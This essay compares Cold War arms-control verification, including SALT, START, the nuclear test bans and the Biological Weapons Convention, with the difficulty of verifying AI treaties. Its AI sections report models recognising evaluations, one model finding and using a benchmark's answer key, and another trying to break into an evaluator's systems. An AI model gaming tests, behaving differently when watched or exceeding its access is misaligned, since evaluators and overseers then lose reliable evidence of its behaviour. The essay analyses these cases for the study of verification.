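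A Soviet delegate later summarized the argument to the American broadcaster WGBH by saying that a defender needed at least three interceptors to stop one missile, and that each interceptor cost as much as the missile. Someone could see from this that the defender would run out of money first without knowing how either weapon worked. Checking compliance with the treaty also took little technical knowledge. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

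But by then Washington had changed its mind. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences that included weapons in space, and his government reinterpreted the treaty to allow tests in space. In December 1989 the Americans showed eight leading Soviet scientists two of the laboratories involved. Nazarkin, who went with them, could see how much the work interested them, but says the visit had no effect on the Soviet position. Seeing the equipment could not settle the dispute, which was about what the treaty allowed.

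### Why the talks counted launchers

SALT I was meant to make a successful first strike less likely, and the chance of success depended on how many warheads each side could deliver. Neither side could count the other's warheads, because they are small and kept indoors or under a missile's nose cone, where satellites can't see them. Missile silos were easier to count because they are large, take many months to dig and never move. Submarines with missile tubes were also easy to photograph in the shipyard. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. By American estimates, the agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,618 on the Soviet side and 1,054 on the American, although it did not state either number.

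According to Sokov, this method left out heavy bombers, stored missiles, warhead stockpiles and all shorter-range nuclear weapons. A more serious omission was the MIRV, a missile carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. The Americans began deploying MIRVs in 1970, and a missile with three warheads counted the same toward the limit as a missile with one. The Soviet Union accepted this although it had no MIRVs. It tested its own in 1973 and eventually put more warheads on each missile than the Americans did.

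The failure to ban MIRVs seems not to have come from a lack of knowledge. A member of the American delegation told WGBH that a ban on testing was "the real handle" for verifying a MIRV ban. No general would rely on a MIRV that had never flown, and each side could watch the other's flight tests from ships, aircraft and radar stations. The delegation asked Washington for permission to propose a ban on producing MIRVs as well as on testing and deploying them. Without a production ban, the Americans could have kept manufacturing a weapon they had already tested, while the Soviet Union could not even test one. The White House refused. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed that Moscow would have rejected a MIRV ban anyway. He may have been right, but the Americans never made the offer that would have shown whether he was.

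Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, once a side had flight-tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV, and every launcher of a type built for it counted as a MIRV launcher. Where single-warhead and MIRV silos looked too much alike, the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as MIRV silos, including 180 around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine. This overstated the Soviet total, but it meant that neither side had to look inside the other's missiles.

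SALT II never came into force, but later treaties kept the idea and came closer to the warheads themselves.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side got a number of warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Silos and submarine tubes | It didn't |
| SALT II (1979) | Launchers and bombers, with lower limits for MIRVs | Only as a ceiling, from the most warheads tested on each type |
| START I (1991) | Missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them | Number of missiles × agreed number of warheads for the type |
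| New START (2010) | Launchers, bombers and the warheads actually deployed | Declarations, with inspectors counting warheads on selected missiles |

New START inspectors could count the objects on top of a missile while covers hid the objects' design. The inspectors needed training and a detailed procedure, but they did not need to understand how a warhead explodes.

Some counting rules were clearly bargains. Under START I, the first treaty to cut long-range forces, all the gravity bombs and short-range missiles on a bomber counted as one warhead. Nazarkin thinks this was the biggest Soviet concession in the treaty. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one as eight. American bombers could refuel at bases near Soviet territory, while Soviet bombers had to fly all the way to their targets and back, and each extra missile cut their range by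 700 kilometres. Both sides accepted these facts about the aircraft but argued over how much they should affect the count.

They also argued about what counted as "long-range". The Soviet side wanted to include every air-launched cruise missile that could fly more than 600 kilometres, because its interceptor aircraft could reach no farther than that. The Americans first proposed 1,500 kilometres, then 1,000, then 800, which was the range of Tacit Rainbow, a new missile they were testing. The dispute nearly wrecked a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in May 1990. A few hours before his plane left, Secretary of State James Baker promised that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead, and accepted 600. Ignorance of the technology probably didn't cause this dispute, since each side chose its number to fit a particular aircraft or missile.

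Mobile missiles were harder to count than silos because the mobility that hid them from attack also hid them from inspectors. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record of the START talks, shows American and Soviet officials discussing this conflict. The two countries eventually stationed inspectors permanently outside the plants that assembled mobile missiles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors could examine any vehicle or container leaving a monitored site if it was big enough to hold a treaty-limited item. This check required measurement more than expertise in rocketry.

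### The "heavy" missile that nobody defined

The Americans worried most about the largest Soviet missiles, which could carry enough warheads to threaten American silos. SALT I prohibited converting a silo for a light missile into one for a modern heavy missile, but it did not define "heavy". The Soviet delegation refused every proposed definition, so the Americans issued their own statement that they would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The statement did not bind the Soviet Union, which had not agreed to it.

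The two sides agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. But if builders increased both the width and the depth of a silo by 15 per cent, its volume would grow by about 52 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). In a transcript edited by Savranskaya and Welch (1994), *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, an American official from the Carter years recalls the silo clause as an example of careless drafting that made his colleagues insist on precision later. He also mentions a 1974 understanding about air-to-surface missiles that failed to specify whether it covered cruise missiles or only ballistic ones. The SALT II negotiators then spent years on how to count cruise missiles.

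During the SALT I negotiations, Soviet engineers were already developing the SS-19, a missile much larger than the SS-11, and the Soviet Union later installed it in rebuilt SS-11 silos. American critics called this cheating, although it broke no rule that both sides had accepted. The Soviet delegation had left "heavy" missile undefined because a definition would have ruled out the SS-19, so greater technical knowledge among the diplomats would not have settled the definition.

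The agreement survived, and later negotiators defined what counted as a heavy missile. SALT II classed a missile as heavy if it was heavier than the SS-19, the heaviest light missile then in service. START I classed a missile as heavy if it could carry a payload of more than 4,350 kilograms. The Soviet SS-18 could carry 7,600 kilograms. START I halved the Soviet force of SS-18s from 308 to 154, which left 1,540 warheads at ten per missile.

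The two sides had a similar dispute in June 1991 over what made a missile a "new type", since the treaty restricted new types more tightly. Nazarkin writes that the Americans evidently knew from intelligence that the Soviet Union was developing a mobile missile, and that they tried to set the thresholds so that it would count as an existing type. The Soviet experts understood the Americans' aim and blocked it. Both sides knew a good deal about the missile, and this made the definition harder to agree on.

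### What the negotiators themselves knew

SALT participants recall that the two sides had very unequal knowledge. The Soviet delegate interviewed by WGBH said the subject was at first "barely familiar to us, barely researched", and that this slowed the talks. The American delegation included Harold Brown, a physicist who had run a weapons laboratory and later became Secretary of Defense. Its executive secretary, Raymond Garthoff, specialized in Soviet military doctrine and spoke Russian. In his oral history, *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), Garthoff recalls that the Soviet chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, would not explore ideas informally with his American counterpart and sent two subordinates to talk to Garthoff instead, partly because Semenov lacked expertise and partly because Moscow could disown a subordinate.

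According to a well-known story, Soviet officers kept weapons data from their own civilian colleagues. In Allison's telling (*Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, 1974), Semenov confused the American Minuteman missile with the far larger SS-9, and Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him. Ogarkov then urged a senior American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, since "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues". Allison was not in the room, so this account is second-hand.

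There is better evidence for the general pattern, which is that Soviet diplomats were told little about their own side's weapons. In May 1994 former officials from both sides met in Georgia to discuss SALT II, and Savranskaya and Welch edited the transcript. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout the talks, said the military "did not always tell us" the whole story. "We did not even know the names of our own weapons," he said, so Soviet diplomats used the American ones. He called one bomber the Backfire in his telegrams because he had no Russian name for it. When he asked the foreign minister whether diplomats could visit an airfield to see the aircraft they were negotiating about, he was told they were top secret. He eventually saw a photograph of a Backfire in an American magazine.

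Dobrynin admitted to exaggerating. He claimed that the Soviet side never proposed a figure for its nuclear arms, and only accepted or adjusted American ones. Yet Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general at the same meeting, described a Soviet decision in 1977 to propose lowering the overall limit from 2,400 launchers to 2,250. Dobrynin also said the Soviet team in Geneva, where officers and diplomats worked together, was very good. His complaint was mainly about the Foreign Ministry in Moscow.

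The Soviet Union had people who understood the weapons, and it put some of them in its delegation, but it lacked a way for their knowledge to reach the diplomats and ministers who had to judge a compromise. In October 1990, for example, the American secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister agreed that the Soviet Union could replace eliminated silos for heavy missiles. When the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about this in Moscow soon afterwards, the Soviet defence minister said he had no such plans. Cheney went home and told people that the Russians had deceived Baker, and two Soviet ministers had to write a formal letter to clear it up.

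The two sides also lacked a common theory of how the weapons affected the balance between them. American analysts regarded missile submarines as stabilising because they could survive a first strike and retaliate. The Soviet Union had poor access to the open oceans, so this theory suited it less well. Sokov concludes that since 1969 the negotiators had worked without a common theory of strategic stability beyond "rather general and vague ideas", and had to improvise each treaty. He thinks the results were good on the whole but took too much time and effort. According to Dobrynin, when the Americans had more missiles, the Soviet method was to insist until the numbers were equal. The two governments still limited thousands of weapons while disagreeing about which ones were dangerous, which suggests that a shared theory doesn't have to come first.

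### The 150-kiloton limit

A lack of knowledge about measurement did much more harm with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. From March 1976, it prohibited underground weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Analysts only had to detect explosions for the 1963 treaty, but this one required them to work out an explosion's size from thousands of kilometres away.

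The formula for converting seismic magnitude to yield depends on the ground under the test site. The Americans had one for Nevada, where they knew the yields of their own bombs. But the upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal, while the mantle under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is colder and absorbs less.

The revised 1-kiloton magnitudes for the two sites, 4.45 and 3.92, come from fits that Richards and Zavales give in full, for magnitude m and yield Y:

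Soviet site: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08

An analyst who wrongly applies the Nevada formula to this magnitude gets

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or Y ≈ 470 kilotons.

With the Nevada formula, a legal Soviet test could appear to exceed the limit by a factor of three, and any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would seem to break it.

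This illustration exaggerates the mistake. American analysts knew that the two sites differed and corrected for it, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely" violation. Some seismologists outside the government replied that the correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

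The negotiators of 1974 anticipated the problem. A protocol to the treaty required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of two explosions in each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. The negotiators also recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. But the two sides were to exchange this data only after ratification. For sixteen years, American opponents argued that the Senate should not approve a treaty it could not verify, and without approval the data that would have helped to verify it stayed secret.

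The dispute had political as well as seismological causes. The Soviet government knew the yields of its own tests and could have published a few. The Reagan administration wanted to go on testing and had little reason to welcome evidence that verification could work. But the seismic uncertainty was real, and it made an accusation of cheating that was probably false seem technically credible.

### American seismographs in Kazakhstan

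In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Washington declined, partly on the grounds that it could not verify a halt. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismographs near both countries' test sites. Thomas Cochran, one of the three physicists who later wrote about how scientists helped end the Cold War, organised the project on the American side.

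The first American instruments began recording in Kazakhstan that July, and seismologists eventually ran three stations within roughly 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site. The stations recorded earthquakes and background noise. The noise was low and high-frequency waves travelled well through the ground, which suggested that stations inside the Soviet Union could detect very small explosions. In September 1987 Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons so that the stations could record blasts of known size.

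The American seismographs never recorded a Soviet nuclear test. There were no tests during the halt, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments for each explosion. So the project could not settle the dispute over yields. But it changed the common belief that Moscow would never let foreigners run monitoring equipment beside a secret test site, an issue that had stalled the earlier talks for years. The seismographs of 1986 were better than those of 1958, but the main difference was that a Soviet leader agreed to let foreigners use them there.

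In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear bomb of between 100 and 150 kilotons at its own test site while a team from the other country measured the yield there. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

The American team's preferred method, CORRTEX, measured the underground shock wave near the bomb instead of distant seismic waves. Engineers lowered a long electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushed the cable from the bottom up, while instruments at the surface sent pulses down it thousands of times a second to measure how much was left. The engineers worked out the shock wave's speed from how fast the cable shortened, then used that speed and some knowledge of the rock to calculate the yield. Seismic stations in both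 countries recorded the same explosions. Each government also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests.

With these data, analysts could finally match the magnitudes from the Soviet site to known yields. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield with a cable beside the bomb or with seismographs inside the testing country. For any test planned above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to sample the rock. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and it came into force in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

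### Twenty years of preparation

A less public group of seismologists had been working since 1976 on a treaty that did not yet exist. Experts had met occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva, but after a meeting in July 1973 two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). The conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Console was a member for Italy. American, Soviet, East German and West German scientists took part in its first sessions, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

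The group's mandate was limited to specifying a global network of seismic stations, a way to send their data, and centres to process them. Its members did not have to decide how much uncertainty a government should accept, which was the question that had divided the experts in 1958 and 1959.

In the group's first design, an analyst at each station would read the seismograms by eye every morning, note when each wave arrived and how strong it was, and send the figures by telex over the network that weather services used. These short reports were called Level I data. If an event looked suspicious, anyone could ask for Level II data, the full recording of the waves, which was far too bulky to send routinely with the technology of the day.

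The members then tried it out, with three large trials:

- In 1984 stations exchanged mainly Level I data.
- In 1991 they exchanged full recordings as well, over satellite links, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and near Washington analysed them.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 a single prototype centre in Virginia collected data from more than 50 countries. Its bulletins listed 99,212 events.

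Nearly all these events were natural earthquakes. That made the exercise politically easy, since a country could show that its station worked and that it reported data honestly without revealing anything about its own weapons. The exercise also trained analysts, many of whom later worked for the test ban organisation in Vienna, which also received the prototype's software.

Governments began formal negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty only in 1994, and opened it for signature in September 1996. The group of scientists held its last meeting that August. By then it had tested most of what the seismic part of the monitoring system would need, so the diplomats could discuss other issues. But the nuclear powers wanted to keep testing, so for most of those twenty years the scientists' progress did not bring a treaty closer. The treaty has still not come into force, although its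 monitoring system is running.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, the year of SALT I, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. If shared science were enough to make a treaty verifiable, this one should have been among the easiest to verify. Microbiologists everywhere read the same journals, and drug companies and vaccine plants grew bacteria with the same basic methods a weapons plant would use. Both superpowers had run biological weapons programmes and knew what the weapons could do.

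The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections or other formal verification, and biological weapons have no equivalent of a missile silo that inspectors could count. The convention allows germs and toxins for peaceful and protective purposes, so a fermenter may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. Someone who keeps a small sample can also grow a large stock later. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. It saw little military use for them, which made it easier to accept a ban it couldn't verify.

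The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, served as one of its three depositaries, and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected what had happened, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Investigators understood the biology of anthrax, but they also needed to know where the victims had been and which way the wind was blowing, and they could not go to Sverdlovsk to find out. When a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to investigate there in the early 1990s, it found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

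Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

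## Which properties of AI systems could a treaty define and measure?

The nuclear treaties limited things people could count or measure, such as silos, warheads and kilotons. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, legality depends on an owner's purpose, which nobody can measure. Training compute is measurable, but much of what worries governments about AI is, like purpose, hard to measure. They worry about what models can do, whether they follow instructions, whether weapons choose their own targets and whether software influences a decision to use nuclear weapons.

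### What a model can do

A treaty that prohibited any model able to carry out a month of AI research unaided would need a capability evaluation to test for that ability. Testers write a set of tasks and give the model the tools it needs, such as a code editor or a web browser. They let it work up to a limit on time or money, then score the results. A computer can score some tasks by checking whether a program runs correctly, while experts have to judge others.

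METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model. METR wanted to quickly find a level of difficulty beyond the model's reach. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR concluded that it would need to write harder tasks to find the limit. METR still judged, based partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

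A treaty that limits capability needs an upper bound on what a model can do, and evaluations are bad at providing one. They can show that a model is able to complete a task, but a model that fails might succeed with different instructions, tools or budget.

Each of these can change the result a great deal. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour as a function of the model, its context and its scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and feeds results back to it. The paper cites work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In that work, sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their input as a question.

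Simple arithmetic shows why the budget matters. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99.5 per cent chance in fifty. For a task like breaking into a computer, where the attacker can tell at once which attempt worked, a tester who runs one attempt and a tester who runs fifty would report very different abilities for the same model.

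Negotiators could write the test's tasks, tools and budget into the treaty. The score would then serve as a counting rule, like the agreed number of warheads for each type of missile. But a missile can carry only a limited number of warheads, whereas a developer could build a better scaffold the week after the test and improve performance with the same weights.

A model can also score well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. In March 2026 Anthropic reported a case from BrowseComp, a test of web research. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. UK AISI had a worse case in a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems,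 which set off a security alert. UK AISI treats its count of such cheating as a minimum because its monitor may miss some cases.

Even well-informed testers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has set itself an "early warning" threshold for models that can automate AI research, and it shared extensive unpublished data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The two organisations disagreed even though both are American, had the same evidence and have no military rivalry. Anthropic had also recently revised this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A company can revise its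 own definition when it stops working, but two rival governments would have to renegotiate theirs.

### From test scores to effects in the world

A treaty would limit a capability because of its effects, so a test score used to measure it should predict those effects. By 2025 the best models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

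Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals and a stock list that included irrelevant chemicals, but no protocols. The AI companies' safety filters were off.

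Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

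The trial shows that in the summer of 2025, models with high scores on written tests did not enable novices to do a virologist's work. It cannot rule out meaningful help, because so few people finished that the main comparison had little statistical power. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. If a treaty prohibited models that more than doubled a novice's chance of success, even this careful trial with 153 people could not have settled whether the models complied, because the range includes a slight hindrance, no effect and a clear violation.

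Such trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by then the companies had released newer models. A treaty body could run larger trials, but the results would still describe outdated models, and the quicker tests it could use instead predict effects badly.

### Whether a model follows instructions

Governments might care more about a model's tendencies than its abilities. A very capable model that reliably followed instructions would be less alarming than one that sometimes deceived its operators. Testers measure such tendencies with alignment evaluations, in which they put the model in a simulated situation where it could misbehave, for example by disabling a safeguard that blocks its task, and record how often it does.

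The result of an alignment evaluation is useful only if the model would act the same way in a real situation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. "Considered" here means that the model produced text or internal activity about the possibility, which needn't involve consciousness.

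On its own, the 96 per cent figure doesn't prove that a model can tell tests from real work, because the model might raise the same suspicion with ordinary users. For comparison, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which looked inside a model for activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic found such activity in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard programming benchmark and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

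Making tests more realistic may not stop models from recognising them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the dangers testers look for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI. A model given such work therefore has good reason to suspect a simulation. Testers can at least find out which tests are easiest to recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a tool that measures both how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is.

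Researchers disagree about how much this recognition affects behaviour. In experiments by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, models acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed their reasoning about being in a test, and less often when the experimenters added such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do. The effect probably varies with the model and the behaviour, so an inspector could not apply one standard correction.

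Vishwarupe and colleagues show what this would do to a numerical limit. They call the difference between a model's rate of some behaviour in tests and its rate in normal use the evaluation differential:

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in use.

Suppose a treaty allowed a model to deceive its operators in at most 10 per cent of relevant cases, and testers measured a rate of 5 per cent. If deception were 20 percentage points less common in tests than in use, the real rate would be 25 per cent, and the model would pass the test while breaking the treaty. The 20-point gap is hypothetical, but a treaty body would need to know the actual gap for each model it tested.

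More tests would not reveal whether a model behaves worse in ordinary work than in obvious tests if testers report only the average result. Suppose half the tasks are obvious tests and half look like ordinary work. A model that behaves well in every obvious test and badly in all the ordinary work scores 50 per cent, as does a model that behaves well half the time in both. To tell the two apart, testers have to report the halves separately, which requires tasks that the model cannot distinguish from real work. Such tasks may not exist for some dangers.

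*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Companies therefore combine several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one score. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued in steps that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misbehaviour would do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Anthropic listed several weaknesses in this argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

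In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but allowed it to appear without redactions.

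This kind of argument may be the best available way for a company to decide whether to use a model. It would be poor treaty evidence, because a suspicious government could reasonably reject any step in it. And if a model is safe mainly because it is weak, the reassurance lasts only until someone trains a stronger one.

### Looking inside the model

If outward behaviour can mislead, inspectors might want to examine the model's internals. A developer can read every weight in its model and every activation (the numbers the model computes as it runs). New START inspectors were never allowed to see a warhead in such detail. But interpretability researchers are still trying to work out what the weights and activations mean, and most of this is unknown.

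Researchers have made progress in detecting when a model recognises a test and in changing how it then behaves. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which puts a model's internal activity into words, to find signs of test recognition in its models, even where a model had written nothing about a test. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations during a test until it behaved as it did with real users.

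The method worked in that experiment, but the researchers already knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model themselves. An inspector would face a model with unknown tendencies, perhaps from a developer who wanted to hide them. Researchers can now use interpretability to find evidence that a model is representing a particular idea, and sometimes to change what the model does as a result. They cannot yet predict from the weights how a model will act in a situation that nobody has tried. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that developers cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Recent incidents show that they sometimes don't.

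These methods also require access to the model's internals, so a government that let a rival's inspectors run them would expose one of its most valuable secrets.

### Weapons that differ only in software

Two small drones can have the same frame, camera and explosive charge, yet one attacks only the target its operator selects, while the other searches an area and selects a target itself. An analyst could not tell them apart in a satellite photograph, and an inspector examining both by hand might not be able to either. The sensors may be visible without revealing the algorithm that uses them, a point Scharre and Lamberth (2022) also make about bombs, missiles and cars in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*.

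An inspector could ask to read the software, but the owner could load another version after the inspector left, and could update a whole fleet much faster than anyone could build missiles. Scharre and Lamberth therefore consider inspections a weak solution for now. They suggest either monitoring the software continuously or building the permitted function into the hardware. They also hope for methods that would prove how a program behaves without revealing the program.

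Autonomous weapons are also hard to define. A human operator might approve each target, approve a type of target within a marked area, or choose a target and let a drone finish the attack after losing radio contact. Armies will disagree about which of these counts as autonomous, much as the Soviet and American delegations disagreed about which missiles were "heavy", and each will prefer the definition that exempts its own weapons.

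From past attempts to limit weapons, going back to ancient bans on poisoned arrows, Scharre and Lamberth derive two sets of criteria. One concerns whether states want a limit at all. They weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems, and military value usually counts for most. The other set concerns whether a limit is feasible:

- The parties must agree clearly on what the limit prohibits.
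- They must be able to comply with it in practice, including in war.
- They must be able to tell whether the others are complying.
- The number of countries whose agreement is necessary should be small.

They argue that a ban on military AI would be less clear than a ban on gas, which soldiers and diplomats could easily understand, because it might cover even software that schedules aircraft repairs. They think states could still limit particular uses of AI, and that a simple, complete ban on something narrow tends to last longer than a rule that permits it in some circumstances.

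One proposal for verification is to limit features that other states can observe, whatever software the system runs. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. SALT II similarly counted silos of uncertain type as MIRV silos. A ban on all small armed drones would be much easier to verify than a ban on autonomous ones alone, but armies would also have to give up remotely piloted drones, and a state that depends on those in battle is unlikely to agree.

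They also suggest limiting how a system behaves in public. Navies might agree, for instance, on how unmanned ships should act near other vessels, and each could program that behaviour in its own way without a shared understanding of the software. Such a limit covers only conduct that the other side can observe, however, and an owner could change the behaviour with an update.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans on new technologies should focus on a weapon's intent, since technical details may change. In 1899, for example, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany exploited the wording by releasing gas from canisters. The ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently does focus on intent. But no instrument can measure intent, so this advice conflicts somewhat with their emphasis on verification, and the convention that contains the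 laser ban has no formal verification. Large numbers of blinded soldiers would at least expose a major violation of that ban, whereas the wreckage from a drone attack might not show whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

Later research has made the proposal about observable behaviour look weaker for systems that run on large AI models. If a model can act differently when it recognises a test, a demonstration for foreign observers doesn't establish how it will act when they are absent. A simple navigation program on an unmanned ship would not have this problem.

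### AI in nuclear command

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty could state that rule in one sentence, but Scharre and Lamberth doubted that an adversary could observe whether a state was following it. Lin was pessimistic about verifying limits on AI in connection with nuclear weapons, even with highly intrusive inspections.

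Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that it would be hard even to say where nuclear command begins. American doctrine includes five functions in it: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. A rule about human control covers the decision and the order that follows. Shanahan thinks states could relatively easily prohibit automating launch authority, and he knows of no evidence that any nuclear state plans to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions.

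Shanahan expects AI to enter nuclear decisions indirectly, through monitoring. A program might sort satellite images, and an analyst might use a language model to summarise the results for an assessment that goes to the president. If the program sorted the images wrongly, the president could make an entirely human decision based on that mistake. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see.

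If he is right, a government could unknowingly violate a broad rule or sign a false declaration. It would have to trace the use of AI through its own systems before it could declare anything to a rival. Shanahan similarly recommends, for domestic reasons, that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

Even unverified promises have been hard to agree on. The US State Department's draft declaration on responsible military AI said that governments should keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

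### A treaty negotiation in a classroom

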